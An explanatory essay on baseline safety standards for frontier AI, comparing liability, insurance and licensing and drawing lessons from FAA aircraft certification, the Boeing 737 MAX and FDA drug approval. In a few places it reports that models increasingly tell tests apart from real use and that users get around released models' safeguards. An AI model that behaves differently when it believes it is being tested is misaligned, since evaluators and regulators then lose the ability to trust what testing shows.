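# Baseline safety standards for AI: how governments have set them and where they have been contested

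## What a baseline safety standard is and why governments set one

A baseline safety standard is a minimum safety requirement that applies to every developer or product in a defined class. Building codes, car crash rules and food hygiene laws all set such standards. A hotel owner, for example, must give guests a way out in a fire, even if the owner thinks a second staircase is not worth the money, and every rival hotel must do the same. Over the past few years, governments in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have been working out what the minimum should be for artificial intelligence (AI), particularly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

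Best practice and voluntary commitments also make hotels safer, and both are easy to confuse with a baseline. Best practice is whatever the better hotels do, and nobody has to copy it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, but it binds only the owners who made it, and they can take it back. Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies had published or updated a safety framework during 2025. A safety framework is a written policy on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

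Liability applies only after harm has occurred. If a hotel guest is injured in a fire, the guest can sue, and a court decides whether the owner was careful enough. If there is no fire, no court examines the exits. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), Steven Shavell, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, treats this as the main difference between regulation and the negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they took too little care. He notes that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has occurred. Liability therefore costs less to enforce, because if one hotel in a hundred burns, a court examines only that hotel, while an inspector examines all hundred.

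A licence is permission to operate, and requiring one is one way to enforce a standard. A fire officer, for example, can refuse to let a hotel open until it complies. The same standard could instead be enforced through inspections and fines after opening, or owners could certify their own compliance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the same options for AI and would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

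### Forms and triggers

Suppose the government wants hotel guests to be able to escape a fire. It can write a prescriptive standard, which specifies the design, component or method, such as a staircase at each end of every corridor and sprinklers of a stated type. It can write a performance-based standard, which sets a measurable result and lets the owner decide how to achieve it. For example, the standard might require that every guest be able to reach the street within three minutes. Or it can write a process-based standard, which requires the owner to assess the building's fire risks, write and follow a plan, train the staff and keep records.

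Coglianese and Lazer (2003) give the classic account of the choice in *Management-Based Regulation*. They sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Process rules, which they call management-based, apply to planning. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, apply to the work itself, and performance rules apply to the output. Their examples show how much process rules can vary in strictness. American rules from 1996 require meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their production lines where they can stop contamination, set a limit for each point and record their checks. Firms that handle dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in every process and arrange a compliance audit every three years. A Massachusetts law requires large users of toxic chemicals to draw up a plan for using less, certified by a state-authorised planner,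 but does not require them to carry it out.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best form of rule depends on how easily the government can measure the result and how alike the firms are. If an inspector can time an evacuation, a performance rule works well. If hotels are much the same and building methods change slowly, the government can find one good design and prescribe it. Process rules have the strongest theoretical case where the result is hard to measure and the firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI seems to fit this last case, because the result that matters most is a rare catastrophe, which nobody can measure by waiting for it, and the methods change from one model to the next. Process rules may still fail in practice, because, as Coglianese and Lazer warn, a firm with no private reason to care about the goal will not carry out a costly plan unless the regulator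 can check both the plan and its execution.

The government must also decide which buildings the strict rules cover. It could choose buildings whose contents would burn fast, but an inspector can learn this only after the owner has furnished them. It could also choose buildings above a certain floor area, which anyone can read off the drawings before construction starts. AI law has two similar options. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra duties or safeguards when a model reaches it. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a law applies, and like floor area it is only a proxy for the danger.

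Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as one possible threshold. They liked its simplicity. A developer knows before training whether it will cross the threshold, and a company that can afford so much computation can probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, and models just under the threshold would gradually become dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by formula as newer models do better on standard tests. A second problem is harder to fix, because a developer could openly release a model trained below the threshold and somebody else could train it further until it crosses. Capability thresholds avoid both problems, but they require someone to assess how dangerous a model is before anyone knows whether the law covers it. The paper made no definite recommendation.

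### The case for a minimum

The argument for making a minimum compulsory has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

The case for a safety standard starts with harm to outsiders. A hotel fire can spread to the house next door, whose owner has no say in how much the hotel spends on sprinklers. Firms have their own reasons to prevent some harm. Coglianese and Lazer note that a food company known for making people ill will not stay in business long, so there is a case for regulation only where the firm's interest differs from the public's.

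AI developers' commercial incentives to prevent harm stop being enough at a fairly clear point, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written by a researcher at an AI insurance company that did not fund the work. Chatbots that confidently state falsehoods annoy paying customers, so developers spend heavily on the problem without being forced to. Developers have less commercial reason to stop a model from helping a stranger attack third parties, because the victims are not customers and such attacks are rare. The case for a baseline is therefore much stronger for severe harms to third parties than for everyday product defects.

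Another premise of baseline standards is that buyers cannot judge safety for themselves. A hotel guest, for example, cannot see whether the alarm is connected. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They add that publishing more information would only partly help, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose independent auditors with access to non-public information.

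Even the maker of an AI model may not know all that it can do. Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem. Particular skills can appear suddenly as models grow, and users keep discovering new ones after release. Testing has since become less dependable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use.

A baseline standard also keeps competition from punishing careful firms. A hotel that installs sprinklers charges more for its rooms, and it loses business when guests who can't tell the difference book a cheaper one. Requiring sprinklers in every hotel removes that disadvantage. Trout lists the race for market share among several pressures that lead AI companies to take too little care over catastrophic risks. Work on preventing rare catastrophes gives a developer no reliable market advantage, and what one company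 learns about safety soon helps its rivals. AI companies also share a reputation, so a careless firm can benefit from the good name of careful ones.

Trout's evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. It includes press reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey doesn't show whether there is too little safety research now. Under Trout's own theory, a race can lead firms to do either too much safety research or too little, depending on how much they gain from it.

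The last premise is that liability fails when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay. Economists call a firm that cannot pay for the damage it causes judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), the standard treatment, explains that an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. The paper's realistic cases include fires at nightclubs and hotels, which can easily cause losses greater than the owner's assets.

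Suppose an AI developer is worth $5bn, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm. A $200m precaution would remove the risk. The expected loss to society is $1bn, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the firm can lose no more than its $5bn, so its own expected loss is only $50m. A firm that is neither reckless nor misinformed would therefore not spend the $200m, even if it were certain that the victims would sue and win.

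The firm's worth decides the outcome, as the same sum shows for other sizes.

| What the firm is worth | Its expected loss without the precaution | Does it pay $200m to remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $50m | No |
| $20bn | $200m | Indifferent |
| $50bn | $500m | Yes |
| $100bn or more | $1bn | Yes, for the same reason society would |

A firm's incentive to take care also depends on the kind of liability it faces. Suppose the $200m precaution only halves the risk, which still saves society $500m in expected harm. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the $5bn firm would save only $25m by taking the precaution, and a firm would need to be worth $40bn before the precaution paid for itself. Under the negligence rule, a careful firm escapes liability, so the threshold falls back to $20bn. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives stronger incentives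 than strict liability, and that under either rule a firm with few enough assets takes less care than it should.

Compulsory insurance can work as an alternative to a safety rule. If the $5bn firm has to buy $20bn of cover at a fair price, going without the precaution means paying a $200m premium on top of the $50m it already stood to lose, so the $200m precaution is worth buying. But this depends on the insurer being able to see whether the firm has taken the precaution. If the premium is $200m either way, the firm is again comparing a $200m precaution with a $50m loss, and Shavell shows that full cover from an insurer who cannot observe care can leave the insured taking none. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance for a single company at about $20bn, and finds that existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

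Trout checked how far this applies to real AI companies, using their finances around mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay a $20bn judgment, while several startups plausibly could not. Trout had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem but came to think it was not. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash to cover an accident.

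This is a fair correction, though the test stopped at $20bn because insurance does. Even some of the largest companies could not cover a harm of several hundred billion dollars. So the premise applies most strongly to smaller developers and the worst outcomes, and the case for large companies facing moderate accidents has to rest on the other premises.

### The same case for frontier AI

"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, was the first full statement of this reasoning for frontier models. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. Besides unexpected capabilities, the paper names two features that make AI hard to regulate. The first is that nobody knows how to reliably stop a released model from doing harm, since users keep finding ways around the safeguards. The second is that models spread. Meta released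 its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites. Nobody can recall a copied file, and this is the main reason the paper gives for starting duties during development, when harm can still be prevented, instead of relying on lawsuits or recalls after release.

They asked for a process to write and update standards, for disclosure to regulators, and for some means of enforcement, because they thought self-regulation would probably not be enough. As a starting set of duties they proposed:

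- a risk assessment that includes tests for dangerous capabilities and for how controllable the model is;
- scrutiny by outside experts;
- deployment rules that depend on the assessed risk, up to not releasing the model;
- continued monitoring after release, with a fresh assessment when new information arrives.

Nearly all of this is process-based. A follow-up, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), kept the same pattern, with requirements for risk assessments and for safety and security measures.

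According to the 2023 paper, no existing model appeared to have capabilities dangerous enough to justify the regime, which was meant for the next generation. By 2025, however, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Objections

Critics most often reply that it is too early to set a standard. They argue that a standard written before anyone understands the technology will lock in poor methods, which firms will keep following after better ones exist. Coglianese and Lazer explain that prescriptive rules can remove a firm's incentive to look for anything cheaper or better than the required method. There is evidence that AI is at risk of this. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk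 Management* that most AI-specific risk-management standards predate frontier systems and address narrow ones, and that researchers still lack a stable consensus on much of what should replace them. Anderljung and colleagues themselves acknowledged the danger and warned against premature government action.

Waiting also has drawbacks. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) restates a dilemma that David Collingridge described decades ago. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody can see why it should be changed. By the time the reason is clear, change is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the current version the evidence dilemma and do not take a side on it.

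This objection is strong against AI standards that prescribe specific techniques but much weaker against those that require a process. A government that had prescribed a particular safety technique in 2023 would very likely regret it now. A duty to assess risks, write down the method and report the results does not tie anyone to a technique, and the most it is likely to lock in is a set of paperwork requirements.

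Another complaint is that standards favour incumbents. A fire assessment costs a guesthouse nearly as much as a large hotel, but the hotel can spread the cost over more rooms. Anderljung and colleagues accept that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. They also worry about capture, in which regulators who depend on the industry for expertise end up serving it. They propose exemptions and help for small firms. The compute threshold automatically exempts startups that train only small models.

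That answer holds only while dangerous models stay expensive to make, an assumption the authors list among their uncertainties. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), gives a blunter answer borrowed from other scholars. It argues that the industry will produce natural monopolies whatever the law does, so barriers to entry do less harm than they seem to. But a more concentrated industry also leaves the regulator with fewer independent experts to consult.

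In Washington, the most politically influential objection to baseline standards has been that they harm competitiveness. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, as Eguiluz and colleagues recount, warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy at this early stage. If American developers must each spend $200m on a precaution and foreign developers need not, the foreign developers gain an advantage. A rule can partly meet this objection by applying to any model sold in the country, wherever its maker is based, much as a fire code applies to a foreign hotel chain. Anderljung and colleagues favour this design because companies want access to the country's customers, who are unlikely to move elsewhere. However, such a rule would not address competition in third countries or cover models that a company uses only internally.

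Rules can also encourage activity. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that because courts make mistakes, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits deters firms from entering a market or trying something new. A society that values innovation may therefore do better to find out in advance how risky firms are and set safety standards accordingly. This result is theoretical and assumes the regulator has reasonably good information. Eguiluz and colleagues make the broader claim that regulation is the foundation of innovation, drawing on the record of aviation and medicines. That record shows that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but not how it would have fared under lighter ones.

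Finally, existing law may be enough, since courts already handle negligence and sector regulators already oversee hospitals, banks and power stations. Anderljung and colleagues agree that sector rules are valuable, but reply that someone who misuses a general-purpose model may not work in any regulated sector. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what administration costs. Ability to pay weighs against relying on liability for severe AI harm, for the reasons already given.

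Liability can also work poorly when the people harmed are unlikely to sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) looks at small firms that sell AI legal help, which often have too little money to cover their mistakes. Customers turn to these firms because they lack the legal expertise and resources they would need to sue.

Even writers who dislike government mandates doubt that courts can do this job alone. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives tort law a vital role across much of AI but finds it weakest in the development of frontier models, where judges and juries would have to define the standard of care. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) offers a strong argument for giving compensation law more attention, which is that no list of risks drawn up in advance will catch harms that emerge only in use. But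 it also finds present liability regimes inadequate, so it gives little support for leaving the law as it is.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulators set imperfect rules because they know too little about the risk, and liability gives imperfect incentives because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone.

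The developer with the halved risk shows why a standard needs the help. If the law compels it to buy the $200m precaution, the model will still earn it $300m after that expense. The firm will therefore release the model, even though an expected loss of $500m remains and other people bear nearly all of it. A safety rule can make a firm take precautions, but it does not make the firm pay for the harm those precautions fail to prevent.

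## Aviation: numerical safety targets and certified design

Federal regulation of aircraft in the United States began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which the aviation industry lobbied for. Before then, anybody could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. Passengers could not tell a sound machine from a dangerous one, so careful companies suffered when careless ones crashed. Industry leaders thought flying would never reach its commercial potential unless the government set and enforced safety standards. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and write air traffic rules.

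In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. That crash and other mid-air collisions prompted Congress to pass the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which gave rule-making, certification and air traffic control to one agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### How the FAA approves a design

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Airlines cannot put a new model into service without one, so this is approval regulation, in which a regulator must accept the evidence of safety before a product goes on the market. The process runs roughly as follows:

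1. The manufacturer applies and describes the design.
2. The FAA and the manufacturer settle the certification basis, which lists every rule the design must meet. If the design has a novel feature that the rules did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
3. The two sides agree on a plan for showing compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, simulator session or flight test.
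4. The manufacturer does the work. FAA engineers, or people acting for them, check the results against each rule, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate. The manufacturer must also show that its factory can build copies that match the design, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate.
6. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer reports failures to the FAA, which can order every operator to inspect or repair that type.

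A manufacturer that modifies a design can apply to amend the existing certificate. The FAA then mainly reviews the changes and whatever they affect. Boeing has been amending the certificate of its 737 since 1967.

The rules vary in form. The manufacturer must show that a full airliner can be emptied in 90 seconds through half its exits, which is a performance-based standard. For equipment such as emergency lighting, however, the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability tests. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, explains that regulators can't set a probability limit for this equipment because so many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can work out how likely one is.

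### One in a billion

For most other systems, such as flight controls and instruments, engineers can estimate the probability of failure, and the FAA limits it. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be.

| Class of failure | What it would do | Rough upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
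| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that system failures caused about a tenth of them. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours.

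Checking the total of one in 10 million would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft together, which the regulators found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk, or one in a billion. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European regulators' version of the guidance, states that the figure of 100 was "assumed, arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the numbers on the ground that safety in service has been acceptable.

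The numerical target applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. A design that meets the target must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is.

This rule pushes engineers towards backups. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if two instruments both fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one leaking pipe could disable both instruments, the chance of losing the aircraft is at least the chance of such a leak.

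### Why testing cannot prove it

The obvious way to check a failure rate is to run the system and count failures. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence.

If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−rn). The upper bound is the value of r at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, or about 3, which leads to the rule that r is about 3/n.

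To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. Even a thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate that many hours.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines possible ways around this testing problem for software. Its example is a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

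They also considered finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six test programs, they calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be fixed before the extrapolation reached the target. For five of the six programs, it would take at least 150,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend would hold until then.

Backup copies of a program do not solve the problem either, because they contain the same mistakes. Two teams can write separate versions, but Butler and Finelli found no experiment that could show such versions fail independently at the rates required. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest reliability can be scientifically claimed for software.

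### Software assurance levels

Aviation regulators switched to process-based standards for the part of the aircraft they could not measure. The FAA acknowledges that complex integrated systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively, so it instead accepts evidence of "development assurance", meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code.

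For software, the accepted method is a document called DO-178, published by RTCA, a private non-profit body. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, trace its history. The first version appeared in 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 expanded the number of software levels, and the current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and mostly clarifies the 1992 text. The level depends on the worst thing the software could do to the aircraft if it misbehaved. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, the number of objectives the developer must meet falls as the consequences become milder:

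- Level A (catastrophic): 71 objectives
- Level B (hazardous): 69
- Level C (major): 62
- Level D (minor): 26
- Level E (no effect on safety): none

An objective might be that the detailed requirements correctly refine the requirements for the whole system, or that the developer tracks every version of every file. The higher levels also require more thorough testing. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level A, the developer must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

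Meeting all 71 objectives in DO-178 does not establish that software fails less than once in a billion hours, because nobody has a formula that turns the objectives into a failure rate. The case for the standard rests on engineering judgement and a good record in service.

Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that DO-178 leaves implicit, from its individual objectives up to the conclusion that the software is acceptably safe. They found that it relies heavily on a separate safety process and on the system's requirements, both of which lie outside DO-178. Meeting the objectives can show that software does what its requirements specify. But if the requirements are dangerous, or if somebody has underestimated the consequences of a malfunction, a developer can meet every objective and still produce a dangerous program.

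### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and Congress has long allowed it to delegate. Since 2009 the agency has authorised Boeing as an organisation to approve much of its own compliance work. Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, make the findings on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

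The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under an amended version of the 1967 certificate. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

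The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing had misclassified the hazard. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

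Several official inquiries examined how this got through:

- Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) faulted the assumptions about pilots and the reliance on one sensor.
- A review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, including the FAA itself (2019), found that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. The FAA knew too little about it to judge independently whether the classification was right.
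- Staff of the US House transportation committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. They also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. Their report blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

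The House investigators also publicised an FAA estimate, made after the first crash, that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Another panel, appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, defended the system in January 2020, reporting that delegation was sound. It was also not persuaded that a completely new type certificate would have produced a safer aircraft. That second point is reasonable, since a new certificate would have relied on the same assumption about pilots. But it does little to excuse an arrangement in which only the company that made the assumption had the evidence against it.

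Congress kept delegation but tightened its rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf, and penalises companies that interfere with those employees. The FAA must now validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical design features before delegating findings on them.

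The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out another instruction in the Act, that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots must respond. Manufacturers should also verify that crews will notice a warning and can act in time. The FAA adds that estimating the probability of crew error is not yet feasible, so the one-in-a-billion calculation still leaves out a factor that was decisive in both crashes.

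### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178 assumes that engineers write requirements and then write code that meets them. Machine learning breaks this assumption. An engineer can train a neural network to recognise runways in camera images, but nobody can state in advance what each of its internal numbers should be. Testing every line of the network's code also reveals little, because a single image may be enough to run them all.

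Europe has gone further than the United States in adapting its rules to AI. According to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set up a task force in 2018 and published its first usable guidance in 2021. A later version, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, extends development assurance to machine learning. A developer defines the system's operating conditions, shows that the training data represent them, and provides evidence that the model will perform on unseen data.

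On 10 November 2025, EASA made its first formal proposal to turn this guidance into rules, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The EU's AI Act explains the timing. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Act applies directly to AI in products such as toys, but for civil aviation mostly leaves sector law to incorporate the requirements. EASA describes its proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

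The proposal covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works with a person as part of a team. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves other techniques, including generative AI, for later. EASA invited comments for three months. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal, applying the general framework to particular parts of aviation, was still to come.

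EASA (2026) consulted until August on draft guidance for Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise remotely or be absent altogether. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles but imposes no requirements. Its most useful distinction is between "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A frozen model at least stays the same as the one the regulator examined. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and move to higher-risk ones as it gains experience.

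### What carries over to general-purpose AI

AI regulators could copy aviation's approval process fairly directly. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a version for frontier models. A developer planning to train a model above a compute threshold would first need the regulator's authorisation. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a certification basis and a set of experiments. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify the conditions of release and the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

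The proposal cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths from 2010 until the proposal was written, with more than 10 million flights a year. The record has since worsened, with 67 people killed in January 2025 when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington. It is also hard to say how much certification contributed to this record, since pilot training and air traffic control improved too. *Certified Safe* lists among the main difficulties of its approach writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to show they are met. In aviation, these requirements and experiments are specific to aircraft.

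An aircraft has a defined function, so engineers can list the ways it might be lost and check whether the British regulators' arbitrary figure of one hundred failure conditions is roughly right. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice or help plan an attack, and its users keep finding more uses. Without a list of failure conditions, a regulator cannot divide a total risk among them or apply the single-failure rule.

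AI is easier to test than aircraft in one respect. Aircraft accumulate flight hours slowly, but 10,000 copies of a model, each answering one question every ten seconds, would answer three billion questions in 35 days. By the 3/n rule, a clean record would show that the model fails on fewer than one question in a billion, provided that somebody could reliably mark all three billion answers. But the rule assumes that the test questions are a random sample of those the model will meet in use, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for questions that make the model fail. The *International AI Safety Report* also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a long clean record may be weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the test.

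Aviation also changes slowly. DO-178's 1992 text survives largely intact, and regulators can spend years on a design that will fly for decades. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI company may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts its models and the software around them. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Their proposal resembles the amended type certificate. The 737 MAX shows how that approach can go wrong, because the review covers only what the developer reports as a change and depends on the developer describing it properly.

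Sharing accident data should be the easiest part of aviation safety to copy for AI. Independent investigators publish the causes of air crashes, and the FAA can then order a repair on every aircraft of the same type. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An AI failure may be easier to hide than a crash, however, because the evidence may sit in logs that only the developer can read. An AI reporting system would therefore have to make disclosure mandatory, which legislators could do without first agreeing on a numerical target.

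## Medicines and medical devices: proof before sale

Drug regulators rely on experiments because nobody can reliably calculate what a new molecule will do inside a patient, whereas engineers can often calculate how an aircraft design might fail before anyone builds it. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must run and pay for these experiments and convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the results. This is approval regulation, as in aviation, and many people who want governments to approve AI models before release have the drug system in mind.

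### From sulfanilamide to thalidomide

In 1937 American law did not require new drugs to be tested for safety. Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, had worked well as a tablet and a powder, and the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it around the country. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

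The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, going through sales slips one by one. They retrieved about 234 of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk the rest.

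A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. According to the FDA's own history, the Act required a manufacturer to prove to the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, tested this arrangement in the early 1960s. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug when its American distributor applied. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused the application because the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide.

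Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company had already given it to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge. About 20,000 American patients took it in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed babies in the United States, all before it had been sold there.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) lists the changes. The amendments ended the 60-day default, so no company could sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it. Trial participants had to give informed consent, and companies had to report serious side effects after approval. Manufacturers also had to prove through adequate and well-controlled clinical studies that a drug worked.

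The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had stopped it under the 1938 safety rule. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning against high drug prices and misleading advertising since 1959, and the scandal gave his bill the support it needed. Critics of the FDA have emphasized this mismatch between the disaster and the requirement.

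### How a drug wins approval

A company starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then sends the FDA its safety data and a plan for testing the drug in people, and must wait 30 days before beginning. The agency can stop a trial at any time, by an order known as a clinical hold, if it finds an unreasonable risk to the participants. The trials usually run in three phases, with a fourth after approval. The FDA gives these typical figures:

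| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs of benefit, side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Benefit and rarer side effects | 25–30% |
| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand patients | Continued monitoring | Not applicable |

Multiplying the shares together, about six in every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through phase 3.

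In a typical phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and compare the two groups on a result they chose in advance, called the endpoint. The endpoint might be survival after five years or a fall in blood pressure. The company can ask the FDA to agree in writing to the trial's design and size. Once testing begins, the agency can change that agreement only with the company's consent or if a substantial scientific issue emerges.

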